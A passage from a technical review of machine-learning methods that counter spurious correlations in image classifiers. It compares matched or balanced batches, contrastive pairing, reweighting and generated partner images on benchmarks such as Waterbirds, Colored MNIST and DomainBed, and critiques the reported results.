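In the published table for training with few labels, the MoCo and BYOL results for matched batches after 200 passes appear to be swapped. With labels for 1% of ImageNet, the table lists 43.8% for MoCo and 54.8% for BYOL with random batches, but 57.4% for MoCo and 46.5% for BYOL with matched batches. These figures imply that matching helped MoCo by 13.6 points and hurt BYOL by 8.3. Switching the two matched results makes the gains 2.7 and 2.6 points, similar to the 1.6 and 2.6 points after 1,000 passes. The figures for 10% of the labels fit the same explanation. The text also describes the improvement after 1,000 passes as more than 3%, but the table's largest gain at that point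 is 2.8 points.

Qiang and colleagues' tests on data with known spurious correlations are more relevant. On Waterbirds, matching raised SimCLR's worst-group accuracy from 19.2% to 24.9%. On a ten-class version of Colored MNIST with reversed colours at test, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 23.5%, where guessing would give about 10%. Despite these gains, the networks still relied heavily on the nuisance. On PACS, the printed averages do not match the accuracies reported for the four styles. Recalculating them reduces SimCLR's gain from 4.3 to 2.9 points.

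### Pairing the same class across nuisances

With labels, a program can also match examples on class and use two that have different nuisances as a positive pair. The table lists the four possible partners for a cow on grass.

| Partner | Effect of the loss | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand | Pulls together | The ground doesn't matter |
| Camel on grass | Pushes apart | The animal matters |
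| Another cow on grass | Pulls together | Either cue works |
| Camel on sand | Pushes apart | Either cue works |

If 90% of the animals stand on their usual ground, the last two kinds also make up 90% of the comparisons for this anchor in a random batch. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, use only the first two. They don't need nuisance labels, because they first train an ordinary classifier and treat its predictions as a guess at the nuisance. For example, a camel that this classifier labels a cow is probably standing on grass. A positive has the anchor's class but a different prediction, and a negative has a different class but the same prediction. They then train a second model on a weighted sum of the contrastive loss and the usual classification loss.

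They also prove a bound for each class. Let A be the largest average distance between the vectors of two groups within the class, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. With probability 1 − δ,

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B · C₁ · A + C₂ · √( 8 ln(G/δ) / n )

B limits the size of the last layer's weights, C₁ limits how fast the loss can change, and C₂ limits the loss itself. G is the number of groups in the class, and n is the size of the smallest group. Pulling the groups together lowers the first term, but the second can still be large. For the 56 images of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, it is 73% of the maximum loss at 95% confidence. The bound is also useful only if the average loss is low, because a network that gives every image the same vector has A = 0 but cannot tell the classes apart.

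Zhang and colleagues' method reached 88.8% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 81.1% for the best earlier method that didn't use group labels. Over all the benchmarks, their method came within 0.9 points of group DRO, which does use those labels.

Bad matching affects the two useful kinds of pair differently. If a cow and a camel are badly matched, they stand on different ground, and the network can learn to tell them apart by it. If two cows are badly matched, the network learns to ignore whatever differs between them, which may include stable features such as horn shape. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* therefore recommends pairing inputs from different environments that show the same *object*, meaning that all their stable features agree, as in two photographs of one person from different angles.

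The paper illustrates the problem with a stable feature c whose sign determines the class. The network's inputs are x₁ = c + α and x₂ = α, where α is 1 in the first training environment and 2 in the second. The distribution of c also shifts between them, so that each class has the same distribution of x₁ in both environments. Aligning the classes across environments therefore allows the network to keep x₁, and a threshold of 1.5 on x₁ classifies all the training data correctly. In a test environment with α = 0, the same threshold classifies only 62.5% of examples correctly. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals c and always gives the correct class, but a method that aligns classes would reject it because its distribution for a given class varies between environments.

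In a second test, an easy feature was spurious and a more complicated one was stable. Accuracy in the new environment was 57.6% with ordinary training, 59.5% with random pairs from the same class, and 77.8% with pairs that shared the value of the stable feature. The last result relies on information that isn't available in practice. The paper's practical method, MatchDG, starts from random same-class pairs, learns a contrastive representation from them, uses it to find closer pairs, and repeats. It trains the classifier only afterwards, so that the classification loss can't interfere with the matching. On rotated digits and pictures of clothing, the ten closest candidates overlapped with the true matches by about half.

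*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded information to find such pairs in medical images. In chest X-rays, a tube often accompanies a collapsed lung because doctors insert it as treatment. Two scans of the same patient with the same diagnosis, one with a tube and one without, differ in little else. SpurCon gives these pairs a weight of 4 in the loss. Pairs from one patient with the same diagnosis and tube status get a weight of 2, and pairs that share only the diagnosis get 1. The loss averages within each kind before applying the weights, so the first kind keeps its influence even though it is rare. To label the tubes, an expert marks ten images for each combination of diagnosis and tube status, and SpurCon assigns each remaining image to the closest average vector. It keeps the image encoder frozen and trains only a small network on top of it.

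These pairs are useful only if both members are in the same batch, so Nadir and colleagues built two samplers. The *ID-paired* sampler puts images with the same identity together, and they used it on Waterbirds, with species as the identity. The *balanced-groups* sampler includes rare combinations of class and nuisance in each batch. They used it for the X-rays and for photographs of skin lesions, where the nuisance is a ruler in the picture. If the four groups are equally common in a batch, half of the negatives share the anchor's nuisance, so this sampler also supplies the other useful kind of pair.

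The table compares worst-group accuracy with that of a logistic regression on the same frozen vectors, with and without weights for rare groups.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | With group weights | SpurCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.1% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 35.6% | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| Skin lesions | 0.0% | 58.6% | 65.0% |

On the X-rays, the weights account for nearly all of the improvement, and SpurCon's final classifier also uses them on both medical datasets. It does not use them on Waterbirds, but there the species adds information beyond the two classes and two backgrounds.

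An experiment on artificial images better isolates the effect of the pairs. With equal weights for all three kinds of pairs, worst-group accuracy was 60.3%, about the same as for a standard contrastive loss with labels. Giving more weight only to the pairs that differ in the nuisance raised it to 78.5%, and the full set of weights gave 80.7%. The method depends on reasonably accurate nuisance labels. When Nadir and colleagues corrupted 20% of the estimated ruler labels, worst-group accuracy on the skin lesions fell to 54.7%, below that of the weighted logistic regression.

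## What the experiments found

Most of the evidence on matched batches with labels comes from two papers that both used the DomainBed benchmark but got very different results on its most informative dataset. DomainBed contains seven image datasets, each with three or more environments. For each dataset, it trains a model on all the environments except one, measures accuracy on the one left out, repeats this for every environment, and averages the results.

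### Matched batches on DomainBed

Wang and colleagues trained models with four methods, first using random batches and then matched ones. The methods were ordinary training, invariant risk minimization (IRM), group DRO with the environments as its groups, and CORAL, which pushes the network's features towards the same mean and covariance in every training environment. They took the learning rate and similar settings from the benchmark's logs for random batches and tuned only the number of partners, which if anything favours random batches. The table gives average accuracy for two of the four methods.

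| Dataset | Ordinary, random | Ordinary, matched | CORAL, random | CORAL, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5% | 60.1% | 51.5% | 66.6% |
| RotatedMNIST | 98.0% | 97.7% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 76.1% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 86.1% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 67.1% | 68.7% | 69.6% |
| TerraIncognita (camera traps) | 46.1% | 48.0% | 47.6% | 47.0% |
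| DomainNet | 40.9% | 42.6% | 41.5% | 43.9% |
| Average | 66.6% | 68.2% | 67.5% | 69.7% |

The last figure was higher than those of the 20 other methods in the comparison. But most of the improvement comes from one dataset, Colored MNIST. Without it, matching raises the average from 69.1% to 69.6% for ordinary training and from 70.1% to 70.2% for CORAL.

The change in the Colored MNIST average comes from one of the three test environments, the one with reversed colours. When the test environment is one of the other two, in which colour usually agrees with the label, the training data include the reversed environment. Colour then agrees with the label in only about half of the pooled training images, so ordinary training already relies on shape and scores about 72%. When training used the two normal environments and the test reversed the colours, matching raised accuracy from 10.0% to 37.6%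 with ordinary training, from 9.9% to 57.2% with CORAL, from 10.2% to 31.1% with IRM, and only from 10.0% to 17.0% with group DRO.

These gains are large, but 37.6% is worse than a coin toss, so the networks trained in the ordinary way on matched batches still relied on colour for many of their predictions.

On DomainNet, matching raised IRM's accuracy by 6.6 points to 40.5% and group DRO's by 7.5 points to 40.8%, about the same as ordinary training on random batches (40.9%). Batch size is also a possible confound, because adding five partners per anchor makes the batches larger. Wang and colleagues don't report a fair control, which would use random batches of the enlarged size.

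Matching lowered the accuracy of all four methods on two datasets, by 0.3 to 0.9 points on RotatedMNIST and by 0.7 to 2.4 points on VLCS. Wang and colleagues argue convincingly that RotatedMNIST gives matching nothing to balance, because every digit within an environment has the same rotation and so the rotation can't predict the digit. Matching can then only add noise to a classifier that is already 98% accurate.

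The paper attributes the poor results on VLCS to the seven-number code, and the good results on OfficeHome and DomainNet to their many classes, which by its theorem allow a longer code. The evidence for this is weak. OfficeHome gained only 0.3 to 0.9 points, and the larger gains that the paper reports for both datasets occurred only on DomainNet. The theorem also has the gap described earlier, so more classes don't guarantee a better code. The VLCS codes may simply have been poor, so that the partners had different backgrounds.

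### Ten classes and ten colours

The results were much better on a version of Colored MNIST with ten classes and ten colours. Matching raised accuracy in the test environment from 14.3% to 69.8% with ordinary training, and the other methods ended between 63.8% and 70.1%. A quarter of the labels are wrong here too, so a classifier that ignores colour can reach at most 75%. An earlier method, which regroups the training examples by whether a classifier got them right, did about as well as matching, reaching 69.7%.

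The ten-class test is easier than the two-class version in one respect, because colour is useless at test but not misleading. It agrees with the label in 10% of the test images, which is chance level for ten colours. A classifier that still relies on colour a little therefore loses less accuracy.

Wang and colleagues used this dataset to test which parts of the procedure matter. In one experiment, they matched on the true colour instead of the learned code and varied the degree of balancing. With probability β, an anchor got nine partners of the same colour, one from each of the other nine labels. Otherwise, it got nine partners with the same colour and label, which preserves the original correlation. Accuracy in the test environment rose with β. This is the clearest evidence that balancing itself causes the improvement, because the batch size stays the same and the matching doesn't use the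 learned code.

When the researchers matched on the learned code, adding more partners eventually reduced accuracy slightly, which they attribute to worse matches. Four partners were enough in the main experiment, although some correlation remained. By the formula given earlier, a colour that indicates one digit with probability 0.9 would still indicate it with probability 0.19 with four partners. This did little harm because shape is a much stronger cue than the remaining colour correlation.

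They also kept the training environments fixed and varied how often colour agreed with the label at test time. The accuracy of the network trained on random batches fell linearly with the agreement, as expected for a classifier that relies on colour. The accuracy of the network trained on matched batches stayed almost constant.

With two classes, one partner per anchor is enough, so using too few partners can't explain the low score of 37.6%. Either the matches were poor or something else in the training procedure went wrong.

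### Balanced validation and balanced training

Li and colleagues did much better on the same two-class data. They also tested what each half of their method contributes. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier in the environment where the correlation is reversed, first with random batches and ordinary validation data, then with random batches and balanced validation data, and finally with both balanced.

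| Dataset | Neither balanced | Validation balanced | Both balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.0% | 30.7% | 69.7% |
| dSprites (horizontal and vertical position of a shape) | 13.8% | 35.1% | 73.3% |
| CelebA (beard as label, hat as nuisance) | 16.8% | 37.4% | 61.0% |

For two further datasets, they report results only for the complete method. Accuracy rose from 10.1% to 74.8% on rendered three-dimensional shapes and from 21.1% to 59.9% on portraits with smiling as the label and neckties as the nuisance. Accuracy fell only slightly in the other environments. In the beard experiment, for example, it fell from 71.8% to 69.3% in the 80% environment.

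The portraits are the more realistic test, because the correlation comes from selecting photographs rather than painting digits. But even in the easy environments, accuracy on the beards is only about 70%, which is low for such a visible feature. Li and colleagues added label noise to the artificial shapes, and the portrait results look as if they include the same noise, although the description of the portraits doesn't mention it. The results also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points for the 61.0% result.

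Part of the gain comes from model selection. On Colored MNIST, balanced validation alone accounts for 20.7 of the 59.7 points gained, or about a third, and on the beard data it accounts for nearly half. For VREx, a method that penalizes differences in loss between environments, it accounts for about two thirds of the gain on Colored MNIST. Accuracy rose from 10.2% to 49.9% with balanced validation, and to 68.3% with balanced batches as well.

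These shares depend on the order of the two steps. Li and colleagues did not test balanced batches with ordinary validation data. If balanced training produces hardly any classifiers that rely on colour, choosing among the trained classifiers matters less, and model selection's share would be smaller.

Wang and colleagues also selected models by accuracy in the test environment itself, which is cheating in practice but shows what nearly ideal selection could achieve and so helps to judge the balanced validation set. With random batches, selecting on the test environment gave 28.7% for ordinary training and 31.1% for CORAL. Balanced validation gave 30.7% and 33.2% without using any test data, so for these two methods it seems to capture everything that selection can offer. For IRM, balanced validation reached only 40.1%, compared with 58.5% for selection on the test environment.

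In Li and colleagues' main results, none of the 14 other methods exceeded 10.5% accuracy in the reversed environment of Colored MNIST, against 69.7% for the complete method. But models for the 14 were selected on ordinary validation data, so the gap of nearly 60 points reflects both better training and better selection. In a fairer comparison, where every method uses the balanced validation set, ordinary training, IRM, VREx, CORAL and CDANN (a domain-adversarial method) score between 30.7% and 49.9% with random batches, and between 66.4% and 69.7% with balanced ones. Balanced batches still improve all five substantially, and with them the more elaborate methods no longer beat ordinary training on this dataset.

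### Why the two papers disagree

Both papers train the same kind of network on the same digits with matched batches, yet one reports 37.6% and the other 69.7%. They differ in at least three ways:

- Wang and colleagues match on a propensity score computed from a three-number autoencoder code, while Li and colleagues match on a vector that a network learned by predicting the environment.
- Wang and colleagues choose models on ordinary validation data.
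- Wang and colleagues reuse training settings that suited random batches. Li and colleagues search for new settings with the balanced validation set.

Validation was probably not the main problem. When Wang and colleagues selected their matched models on the test environment, accuracy with ordinary training rose only from 37.6% to 38.4%, so no validation set could have chosen much better from those candidates. This result isn't decisive, because reusing old settings left few candidates, and a wider search might have found a good one.

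My best guess is that the partners themselves were worse. The fraction of pairs with the same colour would show whether this is right, but neither paper reports it.

Li and colleagues show that their pairing greatly reduced the correlation between nuisance and label, which at least suggests that most of the pairs were well matched.

CORAL's advantage fits this explanation. It added 20 points to Wang and colleagues' matched batches but nothing to Li and colleagues'. If poor matches leave some correlation between colour and label, CORAL could still correct it by aligning the environments.

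### Changes of style

On the other six DomainBed datasets, Li and colleagues' method averaged 69.2% accuracy, against 69.1% for ordinary training. Accuracy fell slightly on PACS (from 85.5% to 84.8%) and OfficeHome (from 66.5% to 65.7%) and rose by about two points on the camera-trap dataset. Li and colleagues accurately describe this as doing no harm.

One should expect small gains here, because these datasets mostly test diversity shift. In PACS, for example, a program trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons has to recognize sketches.

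Other methods handle changes of style better. SWAD, which looks for regions where the loss is flat, reached 88.1% on PACS, 70.6% on OfficeHome and 46.5% on DomainNet. It beat Wang and colleagues' best version with matching, which also used CORAL, on all five photographic datasets, by an average of about two points. The comparison uses SWAD's published figures rather than a rerun under the same conditions, but it still makes matching hard to recommend for a change of style.

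### Whether large pretrained models remove the need

In 2022, Li and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features of CLIP and EVA, both large models at the time. The largest CLIP model scored 98.4% on PACS and 88.3% on OfficeHome. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 96.3% and 80.4% even when its training and test images came from the same environments. On Colored MNIST, the CLIP model averaged 52.5%, about the same as a small network trained from scratch.

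A better model would not have changed the second result. Colour predicts the label better than the stable feature does in the two normal environments, so a linear classifier that minimizes the training loss should rely on colour even if pretraining improves the features. Better features might help more when the stable feature predicts the label almost perfectly, as with real animals.

The problem still appeared in the more recent tests described at the beginning. Spurious cues misled every vision-language model tested in the 2025 SpuriVerse benchmark, although stronger models have since replaced those. In the 2026 tests by Zaazou and Thomas, CLIP and SigLIP 2 were still close to chance in their worst group on Waterbirds.

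These failures have a different cause from the one on Colored MNIST. The models had not trained on Waterbirds, so they must have learned the link between birds and backgrounds from their pretraining data. Matching examples in a later task can't remove that link from the model, although it could keep a newly trained classifier from using it.

In the 2026 SpurCon experiments on skin lesions, reweighting the rare groups was enough to raise the worst-group accuracy of a logistic regression on frozen features from zero to well over half. The features therefore contained useful information about the lesions, and the composition of the training data determined whether the classifier used it. This supports balancing in general, but no one seems to have published a test of a current vision-language model fine-tuned on matched batches.

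### Rebalancing without annotations

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 need neither recorded nuisances nor the environment labels that both matching methods require. They train an ordinary classifier, assume it relies on the nuisance, and use its features or mistakes to find the rare examples.

The closest relative of matching comes from Zhao, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*. Instead of finding a partner for each example, they weight the examples so that every class has the same overall distribution of features. The procedure has three stages:

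1. Train a classifier on part of the training set, often half, with an extra term that pulls examples of the same class together. Both choices make the nuisance more prominent in the features.
2. Extract features for the whole training set and find weights within each class that bring its mean and covariance close to those of the full set.
3. Train a new classifier on examples drawn according to these weights.

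For m classes, the second stage minimizes

(1/m) Σ_c [ ‖μ_c(w_c) − μ‖² + trace( S_c(w_c) + S − 2( S^½ S_c(w_c) S^½ )^½ ) ]

where μ_c and S_c are the weighted mean and covariance of class c, and μ and S are those of the unweighted training set. The expression in brackets is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions, a measure of how far one would have to move the first to turn it into the second. The weights in each class sum to 1, which also balances the classes.

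This would come close to a balanced distribution if the features described only the background, but in practice they also describe the animal, so the weights favour camels that look like cows. Zhao and colleagues limit this effect by clipping the weights. Their setting for Waterbirds allows no example more than about 20 times the weight of another in its class.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, find the rare examples by their distance from the class averages. Suppose the label y and the nuisance a are each 1 or −1 and agree with probability ρ, and the nuisance feature is B times as large as the stable one. An example then has features (Ba, y), and the average for class y is ((2ρ − 1)By, y). An example with a = −y is closer to the average of the wrong class exactly when

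(2ρ − 1)B² > 1

At ρ = 0.9, B has to exceed about 1.12. When the condition holds, the examples on the wrong side are the minority. The method computes a neutral mean for each class by averaging the minority and majority means with equal weight. It then learns to scale and shift each feature so that examples move towards this neutral mean, and retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples from both sides. On Waterbirds, scaling and shifting alone raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 87.9%, equal sampling alone raised it to 86.9%, and the two together to 91.4%.

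Kumar uses the blur test described earlier to split the images in each class by whether blurring changes their predicted label, then draws equally from the four resulting groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he used the true groups.

False alarms seem to weaken the method, judging by Kumar's own figures, although he considers them fairly harmless. Only 169 of the 462 images that the test flags belong to a true minority. The test flags about 255 landbirds on land along with 130 on water, so after resampling only about 18% of the landbirds are on water, while full balance would require 50%. The test is more precise for waterbirds, and their share on land rises from 5% to about 26%. Accuracy rose by 23.5 points for waterbirds on land but by only 3.2 points for landbirds on water, compared with 11.9 points for landbirds on water when the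 true groups were used.

### Which comparisons are fair

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as each paper reports it.

| Method | Ordinary training | Without group labels | With true group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional balancing (Zhao and colleagues) | 72.6% | 90.5% | 91.4% |
| Distance from class averages (Li, Liu and colleagues) | 72.6% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| Blur test (Kumar) | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

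The figures within the last row are comparable because Kumar used the same network, starting point and training time for all three. However, he ran each only once and on a single dataset. Comparisons between rows are unsafe because the results for ordinary training differ by 15 points, more than the gaps between methods. The first two papers also give identical figures for ordinary training and group DRO, which suggests that these figures came from earlier work.

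The same problem affects CivilComments, the benchmark of toxic comments. Zhao and colleagues report 75.0% and Li, Liu and colleagues report 79.5%, but their figures for ordinary training also differ, at 66.7% and 57.1% respectively.

The Waterbirds validation set also indirectly helps methods without annotations somewhat. It contains 467 landbirds and 133 waterbirds on each background, so average accuracy on it penalizes a classifier that relies on the background, much as it does on Li and colleagues' balanced validation set. Zhao and colleagues use this set to choose their models, and Li, Liu and colleagues learn their feature transformation from validation data. CelebA is a stricter test, since its validation set has only 182 blond men among nearly 20,000 portraits. The two methods still reached 85.3% and 84.3% on CelebA, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training and 88.9% for group DRO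 with true groups.

The assumption that an ordinary classifier relies on the nuisance matters more than these differences. If the stable feature is stronger than the nuisance, a method may balance the wrong feature. Li, Liu and colleagues checked one such case by swapping the roles in CelebA, so that the classifier predicted the person's sex and hair colour was the nuisance. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 90.6% to 92.4%, but average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.8%. The version of Colored MNIST in which colour is the stable feature would be a harder test. EIIL makes the same assumption and failed there as a result.

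None of these three papers includes matched batches, and neither of the matching papers uses Waterbirds. A direct comparison would need the same network, validation data and number of training images per step for every method. It would also have to account for the environment labels, which only the matching methods receive. Nobody seems to have swapped the representations between the two matching methods while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. A test that uses one representation both to choose partners and to compute importance weights is also missing, so the lower noise of matched batches remains a theoretical advantage over weighting.

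## When the match is wrong

A nearest-neighbour search returns a partner for every anchor, however unsuitable. The partner may have a different nuisance value, it may share the anchor's stable feature instead of its nuisance, or the training data may contain no suitable partner. The damage in each case can be calculated for Colored MNIST, because a simple recipe determines every digit's colour and label.

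### Partners of the wrong colour

In the second training environment, colour agrees with the label in 90% of the digits. If every partner has its anchor's colour and the opposite label, colour agrees with the label in only 10% of the partners, and so in 50% of the whole batch. Now let a fraction q of the partners have the wrong colour, regardless of what their anchors look like. Agreement among the partners becomes 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q, and averaging this with the anchors' 0.9 gives

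0.5 + 0.4q

At q = 0.25, colour predicts the label 60% of the time and shape predicts it 75% of the time. Shape remains the better cue until q reaches 0.625, so a classifier that weighed the two cues by their accuracy would tolerate many bad partners. Real networks probably tolerate fewer, because they learn colour sooner than shape.

Match errors also depend on the anchor, so assuming independence is too optimistic. A red digit with label 1 follows the correlation and needs a red partner with label 0, but of every 100 digits with label 0, only 10 are red and the other 90 are green. Suppose the representation encodes the wrong colour for a random 10% of digits, and the program matches on the encoded colour. The representation then encodes 9 of the red digits and 9 of the green ones as red, so half of the apparently red partners are green.

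The table extends this calculation to other error rates. "Typical" anchors follow the correlation and "exceptions" go against it.

| Colours misread | Wrong partners, typical anchors | Wrong partners, exceptions | Colour agrees with label in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 1% | 54% |
| 5% | 36% | 4% | 66% |
| 10% | 55% | 6% | 74% |
| 20% | 75% | 8% | 83% |

When the representation gets 10% of the colours wrong, half of all partners are wrong. Agreement is 74%, rather than the 70% predicted by the formula for independent errors, because almost all the errors affect typical anchors. Colour is then nearly as good a cue as shape.

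Learned representations usually consist of continuous numbers, so matches are never exact, and they get worse as the number of dimensions grows. Abadie and Imbens (2004), in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, worked out how quickly this happens when researchers match treated people with untreated ones. With N candidates in k continuous dimensions, the distance from an anchor to the closest candidate shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k). Halving the distance takes 2^k times as many candidates. That is 8 times as many for the three-number code that Wang and colleagues used on Colored MNIST, 128 times for their seven-number code on VLCS, and about 2 × 10¹⁹ times for the 64 numbers on OfficeHome. (If the codes lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions, the smaller number is the one that counts.)

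Scarcity of candidates affects match distance less in high dimensions. If candidates near the anchor are nine times rarer, the distance to the nearest one grows by a factor of 9^(1/k), where k is the number of dimensions. That factor is 9 in one dimension, 2.1 in three and only 1.03 in 64, but in 64 dimensions even the common candidates are far away.

The errors also have a direction. Let f be the density of the candidates and z the anchor's position. The average displacement of the closest candidate is approximately

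C · f(z)^(−2/k) · ( ∇f(z) / f(z) ) · N^(−2/k)

where C depends only on k. The gradient ∇f points towards the region where candidates become more common. For a typical cow on green ground, camels become more common in the direction of sand, so its partner will tend to stand on slightly sandier ground. A typical camel's partner will tend to stand on slightly greener ground. These differences don't cancel over a batch. They leave a weakened version of the original correlation, which pushes the weight on the nuisance in the same direction as ordinary training.

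In estimates of treatment effects, the bias from inexact matches can shrink more slowly than the random error as the sample grows, once there are three or more continuous covariates. Matching on an accurate propensity score avoids this problem with two classes, but not with the 65 classes of the OfficeHome dataset.

### Matching on shape instead of colour

A representation that encodes shape and ignores colour does more harm than an inaccurate one. Each partner has the same shape as its anchor and the opposite label. Shape, the stable feature, agrees with the label in 75% of the anchors and 25% of the partners, so matching removes its correlation with the label across the batch. Colour, the spurious feature, depends only on the final label, so it still agrees with the label in 90% of both. A classifier trained on these batches should learn to follow colour and score about 10% in the test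 environment, below the 17.1% that Arjovsky and colleagues got with ordinary training.

On validation data balanced with the same representation, a classifier that follows colour scores 90% and one that follows shape scores 50%, so the selection procedure would pick the wrong one.

Pairs with the same digit but different labels exist because of label noise. A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST contradict the digit, so a 3 with label 0 can be matched with another 3 that has label 1. Each pair then has one correct and one wrong label, so half the labels in the batch are wrong. Without label noise, the closest matches would be digits that look alike, such as a 4 and a 9. A model could still tell them apart by small details of shape, but colour would remain an easy cue. In a photo dataset with a few labelling errors, a representation that encodes the animal would match many cows with the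 same few cows mislabelled as camels.

A representation can also encode both features. If it encodes both perfectly, the two digits in a pair have the same colour and the same shape, neither feature predicts the label, and the network can lower its loss only by memorizing. For cases in between, suppose that a partner copies its anchor's colour with probability c and its shape with probability s. Otherwise, it has the colour or shape of a random digit with its own label. The rates of agreement with the label in the batch are then

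colour: 0.9 − 0.4c

shape: 0.75 − 0.25s

Shape is the better cue only if c, the fraction of the time that partners copy the colour, is greater than 0.375 + 0.625s, where s is the fraction of the time that they copy the shape. For example, if partners copy the shape 40% of the time, they have to copy the colour more than 62.5% of the time.

Neither matching method rules this problem out, because both the autoencoder's code and the extractor's output can include the digit's shape. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues reached only 37.6% on the two-class digits. However, matching worked well on the ten-class version, which has the same label noise. Li and colleagues reached 69.7% on the same two-class test, close to the limit of 75%, which suggests that their extractor encoded little shape.

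### Colours that occur with only one label

Suppose that one in five digits with label 1 is blue and no digit with label 0 is blue. The blue digits then have no label-0 partner of the same colour. Weighting can't help either, which is why Puli and colleagues assume overlap.

The program could discard the blue anchors. The remaining batch would be balanced between red and green, but the classifier would never train on blue digits, so nothing would guarantee how it handles them later. This is a small loss if only a tenth of the digits are blue. If every colour occurred with only one label, the program would discard every anchor.

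The program could also accept a distant partner. Both matching methods do this by default because neither sets a maximum distance. With 1,000 anchors, the batch then contains 100 blue digits, all with label 1, so blue predicts the label perfectly. Their partners are 100 extra red or green digits with label 0. Among the red and green digits, the share with label 1 falls to 900 in 1,900, or 47%, so these colours become weak evidence for label 0.

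*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) shows how much other methods depend on rare combinations of bird and background. Roder and Schweighofer removed all landbirds on water and all waterbirds on land from the Waterbirds training data. Worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% with ordinary training and from 82.2% to 27.6% with group DRO. Retraining the last layer on balanced data did best with the rare combinations (90.7%) and worst without them (15.1%). They did not test matched batches, but matching should have the same difficulty when the search can find only distant partners.

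### Generating the missing partner

If the data contain no images of a camel on grass, a generative model can be used to try to make one. Puli and colleagues describe this as an alternative to weighting. They train a model of p(x | y, z), draw the label y and the nuisance z independently, and generate the image x from them. The model has to extrapolate to combinations that never occur in the data, so it needs to have learned to separate the animal from the ground.

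Roder and Schweighofer separate the bird from the background. People mark the bird in 287 pictures, and a network learns from these to find it in the rest. An image model fills the hole each bird leaves, and the program pastes each bird onto a background from a randomly chosen class. When trained without the rare combinations of bird and background, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of about 92%, 13.1 points more than the next best method, which used exact outlines of the birds. However, the Waterbirds dataset suits the approach unusually well because its test pictures are also birds pasted onto backgrounds.

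In *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) instead keep the background and replace the bird. A segmentation model outlines the bird in a typical picture, and an image model paints a bird of the other class in its place. The new picture has the same background as the original but a different label, so the two can be used as a matched pair.

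Many of these partners turn out badly. Yazdan Parast and colleagues discarded 924 of the 2,412 bird images they generated. When they turned dogs into cats for another benchmark, they discarded 299 of 400 images, because many of the originals showed a very small dog or no dog. Discarding bad images raised worst-group accuracy from 91.3% to 93.0% on Waterbirds and from 81.7% to 85.8% on CelebA.

The filter relies on an ordinarily trained classifier. It keeps an image only if the classifier gives the original class a below-average probability and the repainted region contributes enough to the score of the new class. If the classifier uses only the background, its output would barely change when the bird is replaced, so the filter could reject good partners too. The method also used 20 to 40 pictures of rare combinations per class to learn what each class looks like. Without that step, worst-group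 accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.9%. The best result therefore doesn't apply to data with no overlap, which contains no such pictures.

Realistic scenes are harder to edit. Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, found that erasing a skier from a photograph leaves the skis floating in the air. Generating a new picture from a text description avoids this, but the new picture's viewpoint and background often look unlike those in the rest of the dataset. In their test with 60 kinds of objects in six contexts, balancing the groups with 229,000 pictures generated from plain descriptions lowered worst-group accuracy from 35.0% to 33.5%. Accuracy rose to 49.2% when they first adapted the image model to each original photograph.

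*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports a similar result on Waterbirds. Adding generic pictures of each class lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 70.5%, while adding the same number for rare clusters within each class raised it to 77.5%. Their program can only expand clusters already in the data, although these can be as small as 25 images.

Generated partners can introduce a new cue even when they look flawless. Suppose a generator gives every digit in the 90% environment a partner with exactly the same colour and the opposite label. Colour and label are then independent in the batch as a whole, but colour agrees with the label in 90% of the real digits and 10% of the generated ones. A network that can recognize generated images could predict the label from colour in real images and reverse that prediction in generated ones. This rule is right 90% of the time, while shape is right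 only 75% of the time. All the test images are real, and colour agrees with the label in only 10% of them, so a network using this rule would score 10%.

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that no amount of added data removes this dependence between the label and the combination of nuisance and source, because adding generated images leaves the real ones as unbalanced as before. The problem matters in practice only if the network can tell real images from generated ones, and Qraitem and colleagues cite evidence that image models leave detectable traces.

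They therefore train on balanced generated images first and on real images afterwards. With ordinary training in both stages, this beat mixing the two sources by more than ten points on a dataset of faces in which 95% of each class had the same nuisance value. The model can relearn the original correlation in the second stage, so they also combine this approach with methods such as group DRO. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) also supports training in sequence. When every training step drew from both the 500 real image slices and the 40,000 synthetic ones, there were too few real slices to correct the generator's distortions. Training on the synthetic slices first and then on the real ones at a tenth of the learning rate worked better.

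Another solution is to process both members of a pair in the same way. Roder and Schweighofer train only on composites, so traces of the editing appear with every combination of bird and background. *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (2025) instead proposes measuring how much generated images distort the loss for the common class, where real images are available for comparison, and applying the same correction to the rare class. This assumes that the distortion is similar in both classes, which is doubtful if the generator has seen thousands of cows on grass but no camels on grass.

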